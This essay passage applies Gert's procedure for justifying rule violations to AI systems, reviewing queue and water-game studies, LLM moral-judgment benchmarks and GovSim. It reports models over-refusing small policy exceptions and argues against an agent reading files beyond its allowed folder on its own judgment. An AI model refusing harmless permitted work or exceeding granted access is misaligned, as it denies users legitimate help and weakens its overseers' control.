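Queue-jumping is closer to Gert's subject because it breaks an established rule, and he could plausibly have classed it as cheating. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022), in *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, collected judgments from 301 people about 25 reasons for going to the front of a line. Each participant considered a line at a deli, an airport or a bathroom. For each reason, they judged whether the person could go first and rated the effects on that person and on others in the line. They also rated how much better or worse off people would be if everyone in the same situation cut in. Of these ratings,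 the last tracked their moral judgments most closely.

Awad and colleagues describe this question as being about what would happen if such queue-jumping were always allowed. Its wording is closer to Kant and Hare, because it is about what would happen if everyone in that situation actually cut in. The two questions have nearly the same answer for a diabetic who urgently needs sugar, but they may not for a customer who wants another soda, since some polite people would wait their turn even if everyone knew they were allowed to cut in.

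The correlation doesn't show that people reach their verdicts by thinking about the general effects. Someone who already sympathises with the diabetic may rate those effects more favourably. Half the participants gave their ratings before their verdicts and half afterwards, and the order made no detectable difference for any of the 25 reasons. Awad and colleagues suggest that people had already considered these effects when they judged, but the result fits equally well if the effects played no part in the verdict. Gert thought intuition was reliable in everyday cases, so he might not have expected the ratings to change anyone's verdict about a case set in a deli.

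Kwon, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023), in *When it is not out of line to get out of line*, include Gert's 1998 book among the philosophical sources of universalization. They used 39 maps to make videos of a game in which eight characters queue to collect water. In each video, one character leaves the line and heads straight for the water. Forty-nine people judged whether this was morally acceptable, and another 50 estimated how much better or worse off everyone would be if all the characters felt at liberty to leave the line.

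The participants had to predict the consequences themselves, as people using Gert's second step do. If a map has several wells and plenty of space, everyone can leave the line and get water sooner. If a narrow path leads to a single well, characters who all rush forward get in each other's way. In one video, a character enters a narrow path before his turn. This reduces the total time the group needs and hardly delays anyone, but participants judged it wrong.

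Kwon and colleagues also wrote a program that simulated everyone leaving the line, with each character taking the shortest route and treating the others as obstacles. Its results correlated at 0.84 with the second group's estimates, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. The next table compares several measures with the first group's moral judgments.

| Measure | Correlation with moral judgments |
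|---|---|
| Total time saved when one character leaves the line | 0.73 |
| Time lost by characters who are delayed | −0.67 |
| Simulated result if everyone felt free to leave | 0.65 |
| Places lost by characters who finish later in the order | −0.63 |
| Change in inequality | 0.17 |
| All five measures together | 0.89 |

Without the simulated result, the other four measures together reach a correlation of 0.84. They account for about 70% of the variation (the squared correlation), compared with about 79% when the simulation is included. General permission therefore adds something, but the actual results of the single act also matter a great deal.

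Gert can explain some of this, because the harm an act causes belongs in its description. But if people reach their verdict by comparing two worlds, the results of one act should matter only through that comparison. Here, those results improved the prediction even after controlling for the simulation. The simulation only roughly approximates what each person imagined, though, so the other measures may have picked up some of what it missed.

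Kwon and colleagues analysed each participant separately and found that the simulated result helped predict the moral judgments of 64% of them. None of the 49 participants rejected every case of leaving the line. Nearly all of them had grown up in the United States, so these results provide only a little of the anthropological evidence that Arras wanted.

Kwon and colleagues also noticed a bias in people's estimates of what would happen if everyone left the line. On the same map, these estimates varied with how the group had fared when one character left. The second step is supposed to draw attention away from the single case, but people's view of that case can influence what they imagine. For example, someone who knew that Ben's employer had later bought twenty copies of the drawing program might be too optimistic about what would happen if everyone could copy it.

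Predicting how eight characters would move if nobody respected the queue is complicated, and people probably simplify it. *How do People Universalize?* builds on the water game by varying how far ahead the simulated characters plan and how well they anticipate each other. It then compares the results with people's judgments. People may also reserve the more effortful reasoning for important cases. In *Resource-rational moral judgment*, Wu, Ren and colleagues (2024) varied the stakes in two dilemmas and found that higher stakes led more people to use a more demanding method instead of following a general rule.

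Imagining an agreement might lead people to the same verdicts as imagining public permission. In *Moral flexibility in applying queuing norms can be explained by contractualist principles*, White, Bhui and colleagues (2024) explain judgments about queues in terms of what people could agree to. *Contractualist Moral Cognition*, a 2025 review, treats universalization as a way of finding what everyone could accept. Gert's procedure doesn't require such an agreement, since it lets people reach different verdicts.

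These studies record what people say about others, but economists have also tried to explain what people do. *Social preferences or moral concerns* (2025) cites van Leeuwen and Alger's finding that universalization and concern for other people's outcomes together explained behaviour better than either did alone. In this research, universalization usually means asking what would happen if others made the same choice, which is closer to Kant's question than to Gert's.

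### Language models and exceptions to rules

*When to Make Exceptions* (Jin, Levine and colleagues, 2022) tests language models against people's judgments about rule-breaking. Its 148 short cases concern cutting in line, damaging a neighbour's property, and jumping noisily into a pool at a summer camp. For each case, the model predicts whether most people would allow the violation.

The pool cases test whether a model can reason about a rule it has not seen before. In one case, a camp bans "cannonballing" to protect nearby artworks from splashes, and a very small girl makes a big splash but little noise. Only 32% of people thought it was okay for her to jump. In another, the ban is meant to keep the noise down, and a girl needs to jump in because a bee is attacking her. 70% of people thought this was okay.

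Jin and colleagues prompted InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, to consider the purpose of the rule and what was at stake before answering. This method beat the best existing model by 6.2 percentage points on F1, a score that penalizes both false alarms and missed cases. Simple accuracy would have been misleading because most people opposed the violation in 61% of the cases, so a model could score 61% by always saying no.

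The prompt covers part of Gert's first step, especially his question about harms, but doesn't have the model compare public permission with public prohibition. The scoring also hides disagreement, since 70% approval and 88% approval both count as "yes". Even the full percentages would only roughly indicate whether a violation is weakly justified, Gert's middle verdict. That verdict requires disagreement among informed, impartial people, but survey respondents may disagree because some are biased or have misread the case.

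Models can also make opinion look less divided than it is. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a 2024 study by Takemoto that used questions from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about whom a self-driving car should spare. Larger models' answers broadly matched people's preferences but were more extreme, almost all-or-nothing. If 70% of people would spare one group, such a model might choose to spare it nearly every time.

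Models can also be too strict. *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions* (2025) compared models with people in practical situations governed by a policy, such as a price limit on a purchase. People were more willing to make an exception when the violation was smaller, and were fairly relaxed about going one cent over the limit. The models refused significantly more often than people did in the great majority of comparisons.

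These refusals are weaker evidence of bad moral reasoning than they seem, because an assistant spending someone else's money has been given a limit for a reason, and a person in that job might have a duty to ask before exceeding it. But refusing to go one cent over when nobody would mind suggests that the model followed the policy's wording without considering its purpose.

Later work gives some support to guiding a model through explicit moral questions. According to *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026), Chakraborty and colleagues tested twelve open models in 2025 and found that prompts built around values or ethical theories made their answers more accurate and coherent. The same paper describes MoReBench, which scores a model's reasoning on 1,000 dilemmas against 23,018 criteria written by experts. Scores did not follow the usual pattern of improving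 predictably with scale, and models tended to favour particular moral frameworks. A model that strongly favours utilitarian reasoning, for example, might leave out features that Gert's ten questions are meant to capture.

### Picking out the relevant facts

Kwon, Levine and Tenenbaum (2023), in *Neuro-Symbolic Models of Human Moral Judgment*, divided the work in a way that resembles Gert's two steps. A language model extracted the morally relevant features of a case. A separate model of human thinking, whose steps people could inspect, used those features to predict the moral judgment. If the prediction was wrong, a researcher could check whether the language model had missed a fact or the other model had misused it.

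However, the aim was to predict what people would say, and a feature can help with that without being morally relevant in Gert's sense. If people excuse their friends more readily than strangers, a system that extracts "the liar is a friend" will predict their judgments better, even though Gert's first step would leave that fact out.

*Discerning What Matters* (2025) asks models to give a verdict on a case, identify its morally relevant features, say how important each one is, and explain why it matters. It also tests whether a model recognizes that it needs more information. A model that always gives a verdict may score well on ordinary tests, where the case includes all the information needed, but do badly in a hospital. For example, a model told only that the man with the gangrenous foot had refused an amputation should ask whether he had a fever at the time.

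*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) is the closest match to Gert's test of relevance. It studied how 22 models' judgments changed with the context of a scenario, and compared their sensitivity with people's. Each model answered every scenario 60 times, with three wordings of the question, two orders for the options and ten repetitions of each combination. This helps to separate responses to the facts from responses to the wording or order. A model that changes its verdict because the options are in a different order has reacted to something that could not matter to any impartial person.

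The models' optional reasoning features were off in the main tests, but turning them on made only a marginal difference. This result, like the order of the questions in the queue study, leaves it unclear how much explicit reasoning contributes to a verdict. A model can also respond to the right facts without being able to predict what would happen if everyone knew that a violation was allowed.

### Predicting what people would do

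In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti and colleagues (2024) tested how language models behave when they share a limited resource. In their simulation, GovSim, agents run by the same model play people such as fishermen. They decide how much to harvest, talk to each other, and try to keep the resource from running out for up to 12 simulated months. Even the best model had a survival rate below 54%.

Adding a universalization prompt helped the agents sustain the resource. According to *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025), the prompt told each agent that if everyone took more than a stated amount, the resource would shrink the following month. This gave the agents the prediction that people are supposed to make in Gert's second step. The result shows that agents may restrain themselves when told what general overuse would do, but not that they can predict this themselves.

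The prompt might suit these agents better than people for another reason. When all the fishermen run on copies of one model, an agent that decides to take more has good reason to expect the others to do the same, so asking "What if everyone did this?" is close to making an ordinary prediction. The question is purely hypothetical for John, who knows that nobody else will use the hook.

Researchers have since used GovSim to study other questions. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tests how assumed relationships between agents affect groups of three and five, using models that include GPT-4.1 and LLaMA-3.3-70B-Instruct. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) studies agents that can change the rules that govern them. Both papers study how models treat each other, which may be very different from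 how people would behave.

To help with the second step, a model would have to predict how people would behave after everyone learned that a rule had changed. Neither GovSim nor the tests of moral verdicts measure this. The program in the water game comes closer, since its results agreed well with what participants expected to happen if everyone left the line. But Kwon and colleagues did not check the program's results or the participants' expectations against a real crowd, so the agreement does not show that either was accurate.

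A direct test would compare a forecast with what people later did. Suppose a library announces that members may return books late if they are ill, and a model predicts three false claims of illness for every real one. If there turn out to be twelve, the model correctly predicted that some people would take advantage but underestimated the number by a factor of four. The importance of this error depends on how close the case is to its break-even value. The error would be harmless for a trivial promise like Maya's. But the promise worth 100 units has a break-even value of nine, so the forecast would support allowing a kind of violation that does more harm than good.

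The test would also need a rule change that the model had not read about. A model trained on reports from Oregon could give the right figures for assisted deaths there without being able to predict the effects of a new law anywhere else. The same problem affects tests of moral judgment. Jin and colleagues varied their cases systematically so that models were unlikely to have seen them in training, but published them online in 2022. A newer model that answers the case of the bee and the swimming pool correctly may have reasoned about the purpose of the ban or may have seen the answer in training.

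## Whether an AI system could use the procedure

To use Gert's procedure, an AI system would have to describe an act by its morally relevant features, estimate what would happen in world A and world N, and rank the two results. It might do one of these well and another badly. For example, a hospital's program could describe a patient's refusal accurately but be unable to predict how other patients would react if everyone knew that surgeons may ignore such refusals.

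James Moor, a philosopher in Gert's department at Dartmouth, argued in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?* (1979) that a computer's ability at any intellectual task is an empirical matter, to be settled by testing, and that for most such tasks nobody yet knew whether computers would match people. He described two kinds of evidence, the computer's record of past decisions and the reasons it gives for them. If someone keeps picking winning horses, the record is enough, even without an explanation. But people disagree about which of a professor's grades were correct, so they have to check his reasons for individual grades.

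Forecasts can be checked against outcomes. For example, the library can count how many claims of illness were false. Descriptions can be partly checked, since a witness can confirm what a patient said, but deciding which facts are relevant requires reasons. A ranking of harms cannot be checked against outcomes, because nothing that happens later can show that an hour of freedom was worth more than somebody thought.

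Moor's example of a program that gave reasons was MYCIN, which advised doctors on drugs for bacterial infections. It had more than 200 rules and could explain how it had reached a conclusion or why it needed a piece of information. In a preliminary evaluation, experts accepted 75% of its recommendations, though they disagreed with each other about some treatments. A doctor could check the rules behind a recommendation and reject it if one didn't fit her patient. This check is weaker with a language model, which can give convincing reasons that had no influence on its answer.

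### Programs with built-in exceptions

Lanzarone and Gobbo (2008), in *Is Computer Ethics Computable?*, wrote a short logic program for moral rules with exceptions. It treats an act that causes damage as wrong unless it can prove that the act is an exception. To be an exception, the act must be a reaction to something that gives the agent an acceptable motive, and the reaction must not be out of proportion. They gave the program five agents.

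| Agent | Act | What the agent was reacting to | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Injuring | A gentle invitation | Wrong |
| 2 | Injuring | A physical attack | Not wrong |
| 3 | Injuring | A verbal insult | Wrong |
| 4 | Lying | A valid accusation | Wrong |
| 5 | Lying | A false accusation that threatens a friend's life | Not wrong |

New information can reverse a result. If someone adds the fact that saving a friend's life is an acceptable motive for lying about a valid accusation, the program no longer condemns agent 4.

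Lanzarone and Gobbo meant agent 3 to illustrate an exception to an exception, because violent self-defence is out of proportion to an insult. But the program as printed lists no acceptable motive for reacting to an insult, so it would condemn agent 3 even without the line about proportion. A system can therefore reach a correct verdict through mistaken reasoning, so it is worth checking its reasons as well as its results.

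The two authors decided in advance which motives were acceptable. Gert's second step is a way of making that decision, so their program stores the kind of result the procedure produces but doesn't carry out the procedure itself. Storing results may be enough for much of what an AI system does. A delivery robot, for example, doesn't need to work out each time whether it may push people aside to arrive on time.

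Vague words are another difficulty. To follow a rule against injuring people, a robot has to decide whether humiliating someone counts as injury. Lanzarone and Gobbo suggested learning from past cases, with a program that explains one example by general rules and then applies the result more broadly. A person still has to say how broadly. From a case involving a gun, the program can learn something about all weapons, and if told that a wider class is acceptable, it can extend the lesson to all dangerous objects, including sleeping pills.

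Philosophers also have trouble deciding how broadly to describe a violation. In *Just consequentialism and computing*, Moor (1999) applied Gert's two steps to someone who illegally copies a word processor for a graduate student who could never have bought it. He argued that if the copier may break the law to benefit a friend, others may copy other programs, and "other laws seem equally open to violation". Moor widened the description from copying software for a poor student to breaking any law to help someone, and most of the harm he fears comes from the wider version. A system could guard against this by running the second step on descriptions of different breadth. If the verdicts differed, it would tell the user which detail made the difference.

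### Programs for Kant's test

A program that applied Kant's test would need a formal statement of the maxim, such as "When I need money, I will get it by falsely promising to repay it". It could then try to derive a contradiction from the assumption that everyone acts on this maxim. It would not have to forecast how many borrowers would lie, since the test assumes that all of them do. It also would not need anyone's ranking of harms, so it would give every user the same answer.

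However, the program can derive the contradiction only if it also has the premise that lenders stop believing promises when everyone who needs money makes false ones. The programmer has to supply this premise, so a prediction is still needed, but a person makes it beforehand. This is manageable for lending. A general assistant would meet thousands of maxims, and each would need its own premises about how something like insurance, queues or job interviews works.

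The program would also have the gaps in Kant's test. For example, it would find no contradiction in the maxim of a parent who kills crying babies to get some sleep. Gert's procedure easily rules out the killing, but only by using a forecast and a ranking.

Some philosophers have asked for more than a program that applies the test. PhilPapers' *machine ethics*, an online bibliography, includes Anthony Beavers's argument that a robot could be a genuine moral agent in Kant's sense only if its builders made it capable of immoral behaviour, because otherwise it would never experience the moral law as something it ought to obey. A hospital that wants help with Gert's procedure does not need a genuine moral agent, provided that people remain responsible for what the program does.

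### Whose rankings the system should use

Moor concluded that computers should never decide our basic goals and values, or which of them take priority. He thought this would restrict computers very little, because people rarely change their basic values. But Gert's second step constantly raises questions of priority, such as whether to give up some freedom to save some lives. Gert thought that disagreements about building regulations and pollution controls often come from different rankings of freedom and welfare. On Moor's view, a computer could describe the act and estimate the consequences, but people would have to provide the ranking.

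A later response, *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'*, objects that nobody can keep the choice of values away from computers, because values are intertwined with how computers make decisions. This could be true of a computer's forecast of what would happen if white lies were allowed. Someone has to decide whether a moment's doubt about a compliment is a harm at all, and whether ten such moments are as bad as one real disappointment. If no person decides, the answers will depend on how the program counts harms.

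The objection is good, but it doesn't show that all these choices matter equally. A program can repeat its calculation with different rankings and report which ones change the verdict. People would then have to settle only the value choices that affect the result, and they would know they were making value choices.

They would still need to agree on whose rankings to include. If the system used only the ranking of the person asking, someone who cared little about privacy could get permission to read her neighbour's letters. If it used only the developer's, one company's view of how much freedom is worth would affect millions of people. Averaging the rankings can hide disagreement. In the speed-limit example, one person would give up 100,000 hours of driving time to save a life and the other would give up 700,000, so they disagree about a limit that adds 500,000 hours for each life it saves.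 Their average is 400,000, so a system that used it would reject the limit without showing that they disagree.

Moor suggested a better way to treat such differences. He said that all rational, impartial people would agree that some computing policies are just and others unjust, but would disagree about the rest. Developers should first rule out the policies that everyone would consider unjust, then choose a good one from those that remain, though not necessarily the best. He gave the example of an airline that lets computers fly its planes and then discovers a dangerous fault in the software. The airline should ask human pilots to take over the planes in the air and ground the others. Passengers would be late, but any impartial person would accept this to avoid a serious risk of death.

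Moor explained Gert's idea of impartiality with the "blindfold of justice", which hides who would gain or lose from a choice. Software could apply the blindfold literally by having one program describe the act without names and another, which never saw the names, compare the worlds. This would not work perfectly, because a description such as "the only dentist on the island" identifies someone without naming her.

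### A design with three outputs

A system can combine these ideas to allow a violation, refuse it or refer it to a person. The system first describes the violation and asks for any missing facts. It then takes a range of plausible estimates and a range of rankings that informed and impartial people could hold, and calculates the gain from allowing the violation for every combination. Its output depends on the lowest and highest results.

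- If the lowest gain is above zero, allow.
- If the highest gain is below zero, refuse.
- Otherwise, refer.

The next table applies this rule to Maya's promise and Tom's compliment. As before, k is the number of extra false claims for every real emergency, and d is the value each sincere reassurance would lose if everyone knew kind lies were allowed. All the ranges are invented.

| Case | Gain from allowing | Range tried | Lowest and highest gain | Output |
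|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial promise, injured cyclist | H − 1 − k | Injury (H) of 100 to 1,000, k from 0 to 20 | 79 and 999 | Allow |
| The same, but a nurse is already treating the cyclist | −1 − k | k from 0 to 20 | −21 and −1 | Refuse |
| Promise worth 100 units, injury of 1,000 | 900 − 100k | k from 0 to 20 | −1,100 and 900 | Refer |
| White lie instead of a blunt insult | 6 − 40d | d from 0.06 to 0.25 | −4 and 3.6 | Refer |
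| White lie instead of tactful honesty | 2 − 40d | d from 0.06 to 0.25 | −8 and −0.4 | Refuse |

Each output depends on where the break-even value lies relative to the range. For the trivial promise, the break-even value is at least 99 false claims, far above the range. For the promise worth 100 units it is nine, inside the range, so the system can't give a verdict. If a survey of similar emergencies narrowed the range to between two and five, the gain would be at least 400 and the system would allow the violation.

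The refusal in the last row depends on using only one ranking of hurt feelings. Someone who thought hurt feelings were twice as bad would calculate the gain as 4 − 40d, which is 1.6 when d is 0.06. If the system includes her ranking, it has to refer the case. It can refuse the lie only if its designers think no informed and impartial person would rank hurt feelings so high.

"Allow" and "refuse" correspond to Gert's strongly justified and unjustified violations, but "refer" is broader than his middle verdict. Gert's verdicts depend on what fully informed people would think. The system refers a case if such people would disagree or if it lacks enough information. The person who receives the case needs to know which reason applies. The system can check by varying the estimates while holding each ranking fixed, then varying the ranking while holding the estimates fixed. If changing the ranking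 changes the verdict, better evidence may not settle the case, and someone with the authority to do so has to decide.

This design differs from the mechanical decision-maker that Gert called dangerous because it doesn't force an answer to an open question. It still calculates mechanically within its ranges, so it is only as reliable as the people or programs that set those ranges.

### Ranges that are too narrow or too wide

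If a range is too narrow, the system gives a firm verdict when it should have referred the case, and nothing in the output reveals the mistake. Suppose the range is two to five false claims for the promise worth 100 units, but there are actually twelve. The system allows the violation because the estimated gain is at least 400 units, and the actual result is a loss of 300.

This is more likely when a case involves several uncertain quantities. If there are three unrelated quantities, and each range has a 90% chance of containing the true value, the chance that all three ranges do is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%. An error changes the verdict only if it moves the result past the break-even value, so the verdict will often still be right. But someone who sees "90%" beside each estimate could easily trust the verdict too much.

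Wider ranges lead to more referrals. Suppose a large company's assistant considers 10,000 possible violations a day, most of them trivial, and refers 5% of them. At four minutes each, the 500 referrals would take more than 33 hours of staff time a day. The staff would soon be tempted to approve cases without reading them, and the referrals would then provide little protection.

Requiring every ranking to agree creates a similar problem. If each of 100 people has an independent 1% chance of ranking the harms in a way that reverses the verdict, the chance that they all agree is only about 37%. Gert would exclude anyone who was irrational, biased or misinformed, but a program has no simple way to tell such a person from someone with an uncommon but reasonable view. The designers could make the system usable by ignoring the most extreme 1% of rankings, but this would mean dismissing some reasonable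 people.

A system could also put in more effort when the stakes are higher, as the people studied by Wu and colleagues did. For example, it might apply stored verdicts to late library books but carry out the full comparison, with wide ranges, before disclosing someone's medical history.

Some decisions can't wait for a person. If a self-driving car with a dying passenger asks an operator whether it may run a red light, and the operator takes five minutes to answer, the car has in effect refused to run it. The designers therefore have to choose in advance what the system does while it waits. Doing only what can be undone later is a sensible default, but it doesn't help when the effects of waiting can't be undone, as may be true for the passenger.

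### What changes when the agent is an AI system

Moor held that the computers he was discussing could cause harm but were not morally or legally responsible for it, and that people had a continuing responsibility to ask how competent the computers were and why it was better to use them. If an AI system is also not responsible for the harm it causes, the people who build and use it commit the violation that needs justifying. The second step then compares a world where everyone knows that people may let a system cause such harm with one where everyone knows that they may not.

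Copies of a system make this comparison less hypothetical. Suppose forty delivery vans use the same software, which decides that a van may go through a red light if it is carrying urgently needed medicine. Forty human drivers would differ, since some would be cautious and others would never think of it. But the copies use the permission whenever its conditions seem to apply, so if all forty vans carry such medicine one afternoon, all forty will go through. This makes the question that Kant and Hare asked closer to an ordinary forecast.

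The copies also make the same mistakes. If bad light causes one van to misclassify an occupied crossing as empty, it will cause the others to do the same. Even rare errors add up with enough use. A system that receives a million requests a day and wrongly finds an exception in one of every 200 will make that error 5,000 times a day.

The role of publicity also changes for an AI system. A person usually has to imagine a violation being publicly allowed, but some developers publish rules of conduct for their systems, such as Anthropic's constitution for Claude and OpenAI's Model Spec. A developer that publishes an exception gets some evidence about how people respond to it. Moor mentions an earlier case from 1990, when the software company Lotus planned to sell a database with the names, addresses, incomes and buying habits of 120 million Americans, and dropped the plan after a public outcry.

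Published rules are an imperfect guide to world A, because most users never read them and a system may not follow them. Keeping an exception out of the published rules wouldn't reliably keep it secret, because with millions of users, somebody is likely to find it by trial and error and tell others. Sidgwick's defence of secret exceptions therefore fits a widely used system poorly, even if one accepts it in the case of the climber and her dying companion.

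Users who know about an exception may falsely claim that its conditions are met. Maya could see the cyclist bleeding, but a chatbot often has only the user's word. Suppose a clinic's assistant may give a patient's allergies to a caller who says the patient is unconscious in an ambulance. Disclosure prevents 1,000 units of harm in each real emergency, but every disclosure causes 50, whether or not the claim is true. If there are k false claims for each real one, the net gain per real emergency is 950 − 50k, which falls to zero at 19 false claims. With one false claim for each real one while few people know about the exception, the gain is 900. If the number rises to 40 once the exception is well known, there is a loss of 1,050.

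False claims are also easier to make to a machine. A person who lies to Maya's friend risks embarrassment, but someone can use a short program to send the clinic's assistant a thousand invented emergencies, so an estimate of k taken from human behaviour will probably be too low.

The clinic could have its assistant call the hospital back on its listed number before disclosing anything. If this stopped nine out of ten false claims, k would fall from forty to four and the gain would be 750, minus any harm caused by the delay. The assistant's description of the violation should then include the call, because disclosing the allergies without calling first is a different and much riskier kind of violation.

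Moor compared setting policy for computers to sailing, where a sailor has to keep correcting her course as wind and tide change. He thought nobody could accurately predict how people would react to new uses of computers, so people should expect to adjust their policies. This is good advice for exceptions whose harms are small and easy to notice. A clinic, for example, could publish its exception, count the false claims for a month, and tighten the conditions. It would be much worse advice for a system that controlled a power station.

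### Acting on exceptions or only advising

An AI system could act on its own judgment that an exception applies, or it could advise a person and let her decide. According to the PhilPapers summary of her 2008 article on Asimov's laws of robotics, Susan Leigh Anderson thought the ultimate goal of machine ethics was an autonomous ethical machine, but that a program that advises people was a good first step.

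Moor's distinction between the ability to make decisions and the power to make them supports this. Many people may be able to make a president's decisions, but only one has been elected to make them. Likewise, a system may correctly judge that an exception applies without having permission to act on that judgment. Suppose a company lets a programming agent use one folder, and the agent finds that it could finish its task faster with a file from another. Even if the agent is right that reading the file would do no harm, it should ask first. If everyone knew that agents may exceed their access whenever they judge it harmless, some agents would judge badly, and companies would have to guard every file against their own software.

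An AI system is also badly placed to judge its own case. Gert designed the procedure partly to correct people's bias towards themselves, and a system trained to complete tasks may be more likely to find exceptions that let it complete them. A separate program that gained nothing from the task could make the comparison instead, unless it was a copy with the same tendencies.

The case for letting systems act is partly about speed, as with the dying passenger, and partly about human error. Moor rejected the maxim that computers should never make decisions people can't override. He imagined computers driving cars with far fewer deaths than human drivers, while accidents rose sharply whenever people took over. He thought there would then be a persuasive argument against letting people override the computers. He did not claim that such computers existed, and the argument depends on measured accident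 rates. Comparable rates would be much harder to measure for moral exceptions.

Even when an AI system only gives advice, the person receiving it may not really decide. Moor complained that people justify decisions by saying that the computer says so. A company might announce that a computer has decided on a 20% layoff when the computer only listed the fifth of the staff with the shortest service. A tired nurse who accepts every recommendation from the clinic's AI assistant is no longer exercising judgment, though she is still responsible for the decisions.

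It seems best to let a system apply exceptions that people have already examined and made public, and to have it only advise about new ones. Moor's airline could use a system this way, since he suggested that the airline make the exception for dangerous software faults part of its policy and advocate it publicly. Magnus Boman proposed a method in 1999 (listed by PhilPapers) in which artificial agents take advice from a module that never suggests an action that violates a norm. Such a module would stop the van at every red light unless its norms already included the exception for medicine. People would have to work out that exception beforehand, with time to ask how many vans would use it and what other drivers would do.

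This arrangement will sometimes give a bad result. In an unforeseen emergency, a system may correctly conclude that breaking a rule would save a patient's life, and the patient may die while it waits for an answer. How much weight to give such cases depends on how often the system would be right and how often it would only seem right. Its developers could begin to measure this by recording the exceptions it recommends and checking them afterwards.
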